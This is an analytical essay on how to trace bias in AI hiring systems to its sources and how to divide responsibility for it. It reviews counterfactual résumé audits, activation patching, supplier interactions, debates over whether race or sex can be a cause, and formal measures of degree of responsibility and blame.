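Some researchers examine the make-up of the training data instead of single examples. Wang and colleagues classified 110,295 safety-related conversations used to post-train the Olmo 3 models. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%, and conversations that argued for the group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender. This imbalance may well explain why disabled candidates fared worst, but the evidence is correlational, and confirming it would require retraining the model on a more balanced set.

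Even a perfect attribution would identify only a document. Its author may not have known that a developer would use it, and the person who included it may have had no practical way to read millions of others like it.

### Changing what the model receives

The easiest way to trace bias is to change one detail in a file, keep everything else fixed and compare the model's decisions, as Gao and colleagues did with names. This needs neither the developer's training data nor access to the model's internals. The difficulty is deciding what to change. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. Work history, education and skills stayed the same across versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher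 average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

But the versions differed in more than the name. The man might be a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager". So the researchers took 300 of the résumés and varied the wording and the identity header (name, title and pronouns) separately. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a male header did so in four. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed everything at once and attributed the result to the applicant's sex would, in some cases, have been measuring mostly the effect of wording.

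The direction of the bias in hiring also differs from study to study:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the model decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Whether to call one applicant | A 2023 model favoured men by 1.92 points; most later ones favoured women, by up to 5.80 |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated sex, race and disability | Which of two applicants to choose | Post-trained models chose women 13% and Black candidates 8% more often, disabled candidates 6% less often |
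| Bone and colleagues | Names and graduation dates | Which of two applicants to call | Models mostly favoured Black, female and younger applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and wording | What salary to expect | All five models favoured men |

Differences between models explain some of the variation in measured bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that adding a name lowered the score in some models and raised it in others. Measured bias also depends on the design of the test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and others, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. It also describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned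 comparisons between names was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In that study, asking the model to rate applicants instead of ranking them mattered about as much as the names did.

Published audits of language models are poor evidence about any particular employer's system, because the prompt can change the results. Keita and colleagues mention an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced differences of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these differences. An auditor needs to test the deployed model with the employer's own prompt and the kind of files it receives.

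Changing an input shows what a model responds to, but gives little evidence of why. Sometimes the pattern makes the reason obvious. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) lists 15 US enforcement actions, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against the tutoring company iTutor. The Commission alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. If the allegation was true, those round numbers look much more like a rule someone wrote than one a model learned. There is no similar clue to why Marta lost 10 points for her women's society.

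### Changing the model's insides

With access to a model's internals, researchers can also alter its intermediate calculations. Yahia and colleagues used a technique called activation patching. They ran a sentence normally and recorded the internal values, or activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the words that name the group, which weakened the stereotyped preference. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the recorded values at one place in the model, and measured how much of the preference returned:

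Share restored = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

Suppose the preference is 0.5 in the normal run, 0.1 with the noise and 0.4 after one place is restored. That place recovers 75% of the effect. Yahia and colleagues measured this recovery for gender, race and profession, and also swapped activations between the pre-trained and post-trained versions of three model families. Post-training mostly left the pattern of contributing places unchanged. Wang and colleagues studied hiring decisions and found that post-training did change how Olmo 3 processed the labels. In the later layers, it moved "female" and "Black" towards selection and "disabled" towards rejection.

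These experiments can show how a bias works inside a model, and might help an engineer remove it. They are less helpful for finding a responsible person, because no engineer decided what a particular layer should do. Someone still has to connect the layer with a decision about data or training, which requires the other kinds of experiment.

### When several suppliers' components interact

All these methods require access to the whole system. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that hiring software often combines parts from different companies. A résumé parser, which turns a document into data fields, may come from one supplier, the ranking model from another and the cut-off from the employer, so it is plausible that nobody has access to all of it. Their paper reviews research and regulation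 and contains no experiment.

Suppose the parser in the manufacturer's system leaves a field blank when it finds a gap between two jobs. It does this for men and women alike, so its supplier's tests find no bias. The ranking model was also fair in its developer's tests, but those used complete records, so they didn't show that the model treats a blank field as missing experience and takes off 10 points. More women than men have career breaks, so once the manufacturer connects the parser to the model, women fall below 70 more often.

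The gap disappears if an auditor replaces either the parser or the ranking model and keeps the other. Each component therefore seems to account for 100% of the gap. But removing either of Marta's two penalties alone leaves her below 70, so each penalty seems to account for none of her rejection. Changing one thing at a time gives misleading shares whenever choices interact. The auditor also has to test combinations, and even then the experiments will not determine how to divide the blame.

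An ordinary audit can also miss interactions. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million résumé summaries while changing only the applicants' names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied subtly with the name, mostly at the extremes. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this language made the decisions less stable in both directions rather than consistently harming one group. An audit that compares average hiring rates could miss this effect completely, even though a name might still decide an individual's result.

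Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party can see enough to trace such a bias, even if all of them cooperate. That seems too strong, since they also recommend that auditors test components separately and together, which would work if suppliers handed the components over. The more serious obstacles are practical. Suppliers treat their methods as trade secrets, and the employer may be legally responsible for a disparity that only a supplier can fix. Chien and colleagues also list barriers to information and biases that cascade through algorithms among the problems on which legal investigators need more help from researchers.

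Tracing bias to a particular choice gets harder with time, because suppliers update their models without necessarily keeping the old ones, and employers may not record their settings. To test the manufacturer's system as it was when Marta applied, an auditor would need the parser, the ranking model and the cut-off from that day, and quite possibly nobody kept all three.

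## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

Suppose the manufacturer did keep the whole system as it was on the day Marta applied. An auditor loads it, changes only "Marta" to "Martin" in the file, and compares the scores. This tests the effect of a name, but discrimination law is about sex, and several legal scholars and philosophers argue that no experiment like this can show that sex or race caused anything.

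American courts describe discrimination in terms that seem to invite such experiments. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the court's central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else been the same. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, cites this ruling in support of a causal definition of discrimination.

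### The objection

Statisticians have long worried that nobody can change a person's race, and some concluded that race therefore can't be a cause. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sees this as a practical problem that a disguise can solve. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, is made up as a white man and gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral.

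She disputes the theory of what the disguise changes. Most social scientists accept the social constructionist view that slavery, segregation and immigration law, rather than biology, made certain bodily features into important categories. A Black applicant's schooling, neighbourhood and dealings with the police would probably have been different if he had been white. She therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask how an otherwise identical white applicant would have fared. An analyst can give the question a clear meaning by equating race with skin colour or a name, but constructionists reject that account of race.

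Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A person suffers direct race discrimination only if someone treats her worse and her race causes the worse treatment.
2. A causal model can include race as a cause only if an analyst could, at least in principle, change race separately from the model's other variables.
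3. Race partly consists of social facts that appear in the model as other variables, so nobody could change it separately.
4. Causal models therefore can't represent race discrimination.

The requirement in step 2 is called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) defend step 3 with an analogy to religion in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so a causal graph with an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass misdescribes the relationship. If the graph were right, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same.

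Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to the Berkeley admissions figures. The usual causal graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. But they argue that people's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means as a social status. In their view, sex would mean something else in a world where men and women applied to mathematics in equal numbers, and they doubt that imagining such a world can help us determine whether Berkeley discriminated.

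They also argue that the facts an analyst removes are the ones that make discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but preventing this doesn't require a civil rights act. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex already shapes people's careers, incomes and standing.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to automated decisions. Their example is: "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To evaluate this statement, someone must say what being Latina is, and which imagined worlds are similar enough to ours to count. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three theories of race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct, they doubt that anyone can change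 it in isolation. They reject the third theory, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated.

Part of their criticism is mistaken because they describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race and keeping everything else the same, whereas its definition lets everything that race influences change too. But applying the definition correctly still requires separating the facts that race influences from the facts that race partly consists of, and the objection is that no such distinction exists.

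*Bostock* shows that keeping "everything else the same" involves a choice about what to hold fixed. Justice Gorsuch compared a man fired for being attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Each side changed only the worker's sex, as it understood sex, and no further fact about the employer could have settled which comparison was right. Concluding from this that causal methods can't detect discrimination at all is a much larger step.

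### Replies to the objection

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying how perceived race affects the person making a decision. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what a recruiter believes about it, while holding fixed everything that happened to the applicant before the recruiter formed that belief. Greiner and Rubin admit, in a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". This limitation is serious for a historian of inequality, but less so for a court deciding whether one employer broke the law.

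The outcome of a case can depend on when a decision-maker perceives someone's race or sex. The US Justice Department sued the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, for discriminating against Latino drivers, and its expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. The Department lost in 2015. The judge gave the analysis little weight, partly because it didn't account for factors such as how drivers behaved after deputies stopped them. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, adjusting for these factors is risky, because a deputy who has already seen that a driver is Latino may judge the same behaviour more harshly.

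Kohler-Hausmann replies that perceived race has the same problem as race. Race affects how recruiters interpret everything else about an applicant, so they don't see a neutral applicant with a race added on top. Mossé and colleagues cite evidence that a name alone can change how people regard an applicant's university, home town and work experience. This seems to me the weakest part of the objection's case against experiments. A recruiter who thinks less of a degree when a Black applicant holds it is discriminating, and swapping the name is a good way to detect this.

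Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experimenter can change, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that each stick would keep its effect outside the bundle. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that the metaphor doesn't explain why experimenters choose the names they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan, who ran the original résumé experiment, selected names from birth records and surveyed people about them. Names were useful to them only as signals of race, so they dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American names but which respondents did not recognise as such.

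Weinberger bases his own account on signals. Let C be the category, S a signal that reliably tracks it, and Y the outcome. The experimenter sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, and observes Y. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value of authenticity is also a social construct, but there is more to authenticity than how the catalogue labels the painting.

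The same reasoning applies to tests in which researchers don't swap anything. One study compared the drivers police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, when officers could less easily see a driver's race. If the racial gap is larger by day, the signal of race probably affects whom police stop.

Weinberger acknowledges a problem with his account. If the signal must be accurate, an employer who rejects a white applicant because they mistakenly believe he is Black may not have discriminated against him by race. Mossé and colleagues add that Weinberger must classify everything from a person's university to their social position as a signal of race rather than part of it, which many constructionists would not accept.

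Their own reply, the newest of these, accepts that such facts can be part of race. Suppose someone trains a bird to peck at red objects, and it pecks at a crimson one. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but redness still causes the pecking. "Red" and "crimson" describe the same object at different levels of detail, so they belong in separate causal models. Mossé and colleagues treat race as the less detailed description and names, ancestry, schooling and so on as the more detailed one. A résumé experiment then measures the effect of race if

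P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂)),

where "do" means that someone sets the variable instead of merely observing it.

The equation holds only if the different ways of changing a person's race have roughly the same effect. With the bird, changing crimson to cyan has the same result as changing scarlet to turquoise. But changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues treat whether the effects are similar as a largely empirical question and leave it open. They have removed the logical obstacle to calling race a cause, but if the effects vary widely, "the effect of race" will be an average that somebody has to define.

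### What swapping a name isolates and what it misses

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can produce evidence of discrimination, but says they persuade us because we already believe that people with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. Her opponents could agree with this explanation and still use the experiments.

A harder problem is that swapping a name may test too little. Suppose the developer of Marta's software removed applicants' names and sex. The auditor could then prepare three male versions of her file.

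| What the auditor changes | Score | Interview? |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 58 | No |
| The name, and the women's society becomes a mixed one | 68 | No |
| The name and the society, and the career break disappears | 78 | Yes |

In the first row, the auditor has isolated the effect of the name and found that it is zero. A company could truthfully advertise this result even though the software still penalises the women's society. Amazon's recruiting tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges, and if an auditor had changed only the names on their résumés, both versions would still have received that penalty.

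She would also have created a male applicant with a degree from a women's college. Mossé and colleagues point out that two résumés that differ only in the name can describe very different groups, one large and typical, the other tiny or even empty. A model's response to a résumé that no real person could submit is weak evidence of how the model treats men.

A career break is a less obvious case. Men do take breaks, so a "Martin" with a two-year break is a realistic applicant, and comparing him with Marta is a fair test of whether the software treats the same break differently for men and women. The comparison can't show whether the software should penalise breaks at all, or whether Marta would have taken one if she had been a man.

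Swapping the name on a file is much better at proving discrimination than at ruling it out. The claimant has strong evidence if the score changes, but if it doesn't, the defendant has shown only that one signal made no difference in one kind of file. Mossé and colleagues conclude that a test can show the absence of discrimination only if it covers every morally relevant comparison. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note in *What is perceived when race is perceived* (2024) that social scientists commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. If courts do the same, studies of that effect can discredit a valid claim as easily as they can establish one.

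### Tests of a model and claims about society

Much of the philosophical difficulty disappears when the auditor tests software. When she changes the women's society to a mixed one, the score rises by 10 points. This result holds whether race and sex are biological traits, social constructs or not real, so the developer can't rebut it by citing Kohler-Hausmann.

The objection applies fully to claims about how society produced the file. An analyst who estimates what part of a pay gap or an interview gap "comes from sex" has to imagine women with men's career breaks, or men with women's, and assume that what it means to be a woman would otherwise stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can skip Mass without changing what Catholicism is. Similarly, a few test files won't change what sex means, but a world in which men and women shared childcare equally would.

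Many liability claims don't need such an estimate. In a disparate-impact claim, the alleged cause is the employer's practice, which the employer can change. The manufacturer could lower its cut-off from 70 to 60 and count how many more women pass. The same holds for indirect discrimination in Britain. The objection matters most for disparate treatment and direct discrimination, where the claimant must connect the decision to sex itself.

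Mossé and colleagues also describe a different causal question, which may be the one critics of résumé experiments care about. Besides asking what would have happened to Marta if she had been a man, we can ask what would have happened if society had expected different things of women. If mothers were not expected to stay at home, she might never have had the career break. The answer may matter a great deal to a legislature, but it does not identify any company as the source of the expectation.

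Some tools that explain automated decisions show a rejected applicant what she could change to get a better result, such as her job or income. In *A Genealogical Approach to Algorithmic Bias*, Ziosi, Watson and Floridi (2024) argue that this advice puts the burden on the wrong person if the rejection resulted from discrimination. They want the tools to show developers how their model represents race or sex, including through proxies such as postcodes, and want the people who build and deploy the model to be responsible for changing it.

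### When proxies remain

Proxies make it harder to separate tests of a model from claims about society. The software never receives Marta's sex, so the auditor has no entry for sex to change. The auditor can measure the effect of each proxy exactly, but to say that the software treated Marta worse because she is a woman, the auditor must decide which proxies to change together. That choice determines whether the male applicant gets the interview, as the second and third rows of the table show.

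The problem grows with the number of inputs. If the software weighs 300 pieces of information and most of them differ slightly between men and women, the auditor can't make a male version of Marta by editing a few lines. The auditor would need a theory of how sex affected all 300, which is the kind of theory that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say cannot be right. The auditor's measurements are still sound, since each one shows what the model does when a particular set of entries changes. The dispute is over whether changing that set amounts to changing Marta's sex.

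Some philosophers count a person's housing and employment conditions as part of their race, and this view can affect who is liable. On that view, a lender whose model penalises a mostly Black postcode is acting on race itself, which looks like direct discrimination. If the postcode is only correlated with race, the same penalty looks like indirect discrimination, which the lender may be able to justify. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that causation can't distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact, although she allows that the law may distinguish them on other grounds.

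Courts have so far distinguished direct from indirect discrimination without a theory of what sex or race is. *Dekker* treated pregnancy as a ground of direct discrimination, and *Essop* treated childcare responsibilities as a source of indirect discrimination. Penalising Marta for belonging to her society could be either, depending on whether men can join. An expert witness can tell the court that her membership lowered her score by 10 points, but the society's membership rules may matter more to the legal category than anything the expert finds in the model.

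## How much blame does each contributor bear?

The developer's choice of target led its software to penalise the career break in Marta's application, and a proxy led it to penalise her membership of a women's society. The manufacturer then set its cut-off at 70, although we will assume that 60 would have found equally good engineers. An auditor who can rerun her application can measure all three effects, but the measurements don't determine how to divide the blame between the two companies.

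### Causes that would each have been enough

As with the two arsonists' fires, none of the three faults passes the but-for test, because correcting any one of them would still have left Marta below the cut-off. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe a similar case, in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them during a siege in London. The post-mortem found that the wounds to his brain, heart and liver could each have killed him, so no single shot passes the test either.

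Actual causation concerns what caused one particular event, such as Marta's rejection, rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that lets an analyst run the but-for test on an altered version of the facts. A suspected cause is an actual cause if both it and the outcome happened, and if the analyst can change some of the other facts so that the outcome depends on it. With those changes made, the outcome must still happen as long as the suspected cause stays in place.

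If the software had never learned the penalty for the women's society, Marta would still have failed, with a score of 68, but also removing the career-break penalty would have got her the interview. The career-break penalty is therefore a cause of her rejection, and by the same reasoning so are the other two faults. The older idea that a cause is a necessary member of a sufficient set gives the same answer, since any two of the three faults are enough to keep her out and no single one is.

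The definition also deals with potential causes that never took effect, such as the prejudice of the old recruiters, who might have rejected Marta anyway. A later version, summarised in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), allows an analyst to hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. The old recruiters never rejected Marta, because the software rejected her first. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the software's rejection, Marta gets her interview. So the software caused her rejection and the recruiters' prejudice did not, even if they would certainly have rejected her.

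Whether she was harmed is a separate question. Beckers and colleagues define harm as an outcome that leaves someone below a default level of well-being, but accept that people will disagree about the default. In their example, an automated system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system with a human doctor, who would have found the tumour. The hospital replies that the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors overall, so the fair comparison is with what the policy of using it could have delivered. The manufacturer could make the same argument if its software treated women better than its recruiters used to.

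### From causes to degrees

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this definition into a number:

Degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

A fact's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on that fact. A fact that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each supporter's degree is 1.

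| Applicant | Faults | Score against cut-off | k | Degree of each fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman like Marta who never joined the society | Career-break penalty, strict cut-off | 68 against 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Marta, at a firm with a cut-off of 60 | Both penalties | 58 against 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Marta, at the manufacturer | All three | 58 against 70 | 1 | 1/2 |

The degrees in the first row add up to 2 and Marta's add up to 1.5, so a court would have to rescale them to get percentage shares.

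They also depend on how the analyst divides up the facts. In Chockler and Halpern's 11–0 election, the eleventh voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2 if the analyst treats the other ten voters as a single variable. The effect on Marta's case is larger. If the analyst counts companies instead of faults, the developer's degree is 1, because it could have removed both penalties and brought Marta up to 78. If the developer could also have removed just one penalty, the cut-off would then have mattered, and the manufacturer's degree is 1/2. But if the analyst treats the software as simply biased or clean, Marta scores either 58 or 78 and gets the same result whether the cut-off is 60 or 70, so the manufacturer's degree is 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the same example with voters who control blocks of votes. A voter with three votes has a degree of 1/2 if the voter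 with eight can split them, and 0 otherwise.

The manufacturer's lawyers would therefore prefer to describe the software as one product. The developer's lawyers might reply that a cut-off of 50 would have let Marta through regardless of what the software did, which would raise the manufacturer's degree to 1. Both sides could accept the definition and all the auditor's measurements and still disagree.

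The formula also doesn't distinguish large contributions from small ones when both are necessary. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. Under their definition, each person's degree of responsibility is 1, because the porch would have stood if either had dumped nothing. They mistakenly give the degree as 1/2 and suggest weights to make the first person bear more, but the weights don't change the result. Halpern later called the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggested that legal applications might need a different one.

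*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) offers an alternative that does produce shares. It objects that Chockler and Halpern's degree ignores how many of the damaging combinations a contributor belongs to, and instead uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. The method adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits whichever one tips the result. In Marta's case, the second fault added always tips it, and each fault comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. The developer, with two faults, bears 2/3, and the manufacturer bears 1/3. These shares are no less sensitive to grouping, even though they look like something a court could use. If the developer's two faults always arrive together, they tip the result whether they come before or after the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer's share falls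 to zero.

### What the contributors believed

Calculating a degree of responsibility assumes the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also accounts for what the contributor believed before acting. It is the expected degree of responsibility, found by multiplying the degree in each situation the contributor thought possible by the probability they gave that situation, then adding the results.

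Suppose the career-break penalty is the only fault in the software. When the developer releases the software, its engineers think there is a 30% chance that a customer will use it in circumstances where the penalty decides the result for someone like Marta, and a 70% chance that the penalty will make no difference. The developer's degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. If the engineers also saw a 20% chance that the penalty would be one of three faults, as in the last row of the table, the degree of blame would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4.

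A contributor's degree of blame can differ from their degree of responsibility. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, yet each has degree of blame 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern's formula can calculate blame from what a person believed or from what the person should have known. If only actual beliefs counted, a developer could lower its blame by not testing its product. Their example is a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor should have known, because the side effect was well documented and a blood pressure check is easy. A lawyer has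 to persuade the court which set of beliefs applies. In the case of the health algorithm that predicted cost, the whole dispute is over that choice. Nobody has shown that the manufacturer knew its algorithm understated how ill Black patients were, but it was able to confirm this from its own data as soon as researchers asked.

The same arithmetic can help a claimant who has no access to the software. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises his neighbours' risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. His neighbour Glenn catches a cold that costs him $300. A third of the colds among exposed people come from the spray, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and he owes $100 in damages. At the manufacturer, 72 of the 100 women failed to reach the cut-off, and 60 would have failed at the men's rate. If the faults explain the whole gap, 12 of the 72 rejected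 women, or one in six, were rejected because of them. Without a rerun of her file, any one of these women could say only that there was a one-in-six chance that the faults kept her from getting an interview.

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intention and the other options a person had. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, brings in the second of these. On his account an agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

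- The agent had control over the action.
- The action caused the outcome.
- The agent believed that some other action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made it less likely that the agent was the cause.

The last clause covers cases where everyone can say that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose all members of a firing squad have live bullets and are certain that the others will shoot. On a rival account, based on work by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, responsibility depends only on whether the agent could have made the death less likely. Nobody in the squad could, so nobody is responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. On his account, they are all responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death without making it more likely.

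This matters for companies that sell software. Suppose the developer knew about the penalties but was sure that, if it withdrew the product, the manufacturer would buy an equally biased one from a competitor. The developer is responsible for Marta's rejection on Beckers's account but not on the rival one. Beckers calculates the degree of responsibility by adding the increase in the chance of the outcome to α times the increase in the chance of causing it, but he doesn't say what the weight α should be. The first number is zero for the developer, so its degree of responsibility depends entirely on α. Beckers also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which would require a judgement about how bad the outcome was and how burdensome it would have been to avoid.

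### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, after a series of failures in its programming, safety design and testing.

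The formula 1/(k + 1) can make this problem worse. In the first row of the table, two faults keep a woman out and each has degree 1. If the software then learns a third way of marking her down, she is worse off, because correcting any single fault no longer helps her, yet the degree of each original fault falls from 1 to 1/2. With 1,001 voters and a unanimous result, each voter's degree is 1/501. A company could therefore have a lower degree if it had many partners who were also at fault.

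Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law usually does not reduce a defendant's responsibility because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If two people throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, their formula gives each thrower a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from whichever thrower can pay. A statute can instead divide liability by relative fault, as Colorado's does. Claimants would then lose money if each contributor's degree of responsibility shrank as the number of contributors grew.

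Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, address part of the problem with a family of measures in which an agent can't lower its degree of responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change for the outcome to differ. For example, a developer could not halve its responsibility by building a second bias into the same model. But the rule covers only an agent's own actions, so it would not obviously stop a company from moving half the work to a supplier. When they corrected for two flaws they identify in the standard definition of a cause, the maximum total change in players' degrees of responsibility in a simulated card game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. If someone presented such a number in court, an opposing expert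 would probably present a very different one.

The degree of responsibility is more useful for choosing a remedy than for allocating blame. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. The three faults in Marta's case each have degree 1/2, so a judge would know that ordering the manufacturer only to lower its cut-off to 60 would not have got her an interview.

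### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. The people who build and use such a machine can't predict or fully control what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them for it, and blaming the machine makes little sense. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, having many contributors reduces each one's degree of responsibility. In a responsibility gap, nobody thought the harm likely, so everyone's degree of blame is close to 0 even if one company's fault was decisive.

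*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) summarises replies to the responsibility gap. Some philosophers say that designers and manufacturers should answer for a learning system as they would for any other tool. Others want the people who supervise a system to accept responsibility for it before they deploy it. A third group would share responsibility between people and the systems themselves, though critics dismiss this as meaningless because a machine doesn't understand blame. Sceptics doubt that the gap exists, since moral practices have adapted to new technology before.

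Matthias's argument is strongest for single decisions. No engineer at the developer could have predicted that the software would give Marta a score of 58. But the developer could have checked whether women as a group score lower than men without predicting any individual score. Disparities between groups are among the easier faults to find in a learning system, and developers have known to look for them at least since reporters wrote about Amazon's recruiting tool in 2018. In most cases of algorithmic bias, then, the apparent responsibility gap is a failure to test, and a developer's blame should depend on what testing would have shown. Cases are harder when bias comes from the interaction of parts that different suppliers made and tested separately. The gap is then real unless somebody has a duty to test the combination.

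### The person nearest the harm

When nobody is obviously to blame, people usually blame someone anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system often protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the criticism fell on the control-room operators and the pilots. The prosecution of the safety driver in the Uber crash fits the same pattern.

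Degrees of responsibility can reproduce it too. Suppose a recruiter at the manufacturer has to confirm every rejection and could have overruled Marta's. The recruiter's decision passes the but-for test, so her degree of responsibility is 1, while each of the three faults behind the score has a degree of 1/2. The last person with a veto will always have a degree of 1. But if the recruiter had no reason to doubt the score and no time to check it, her degree of blame for an unfair rejection may be close to 0, which is a good reason for courts and journalists to consider both measures.

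*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes a rule for dividing responsibility for errors between a person and an AI system. It criticizes the Shapley value because that method can assign more blame to whoever does more of the work. Its framework covers systems that decide the easy cases and flag the uncertain ones for a person. If a person working alone would not have made the error, it counts as avoidable, and responsibility lies with the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism. If the person would have made it too, it counts as inevitable, and the person is responsible only if the system flagged the case.

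Researchers tested the framework on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. The stand-in for a doctor, working alone, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.896. The combined system scored lower, at 0.831, and made 158 errors.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
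| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The person |

The person is held responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors, which is far from being a crumple zone. But the doctor in the experiment was a second, stronger neural network, so the result illustrates the rule and is not evidence about real doctors. Responsibility for the 83 errors in the middle row is also hard to justify causally, because the doctor would have made the same mistakes if the cases had been flagged. Qi and colleagues accept this but assign responsibility anyway, on the ground that a responsible system ought to ask for help when it might be wrong. That standard may be sensible, but it bases responsibility on a duty to ask for help rather than on causing the errors.

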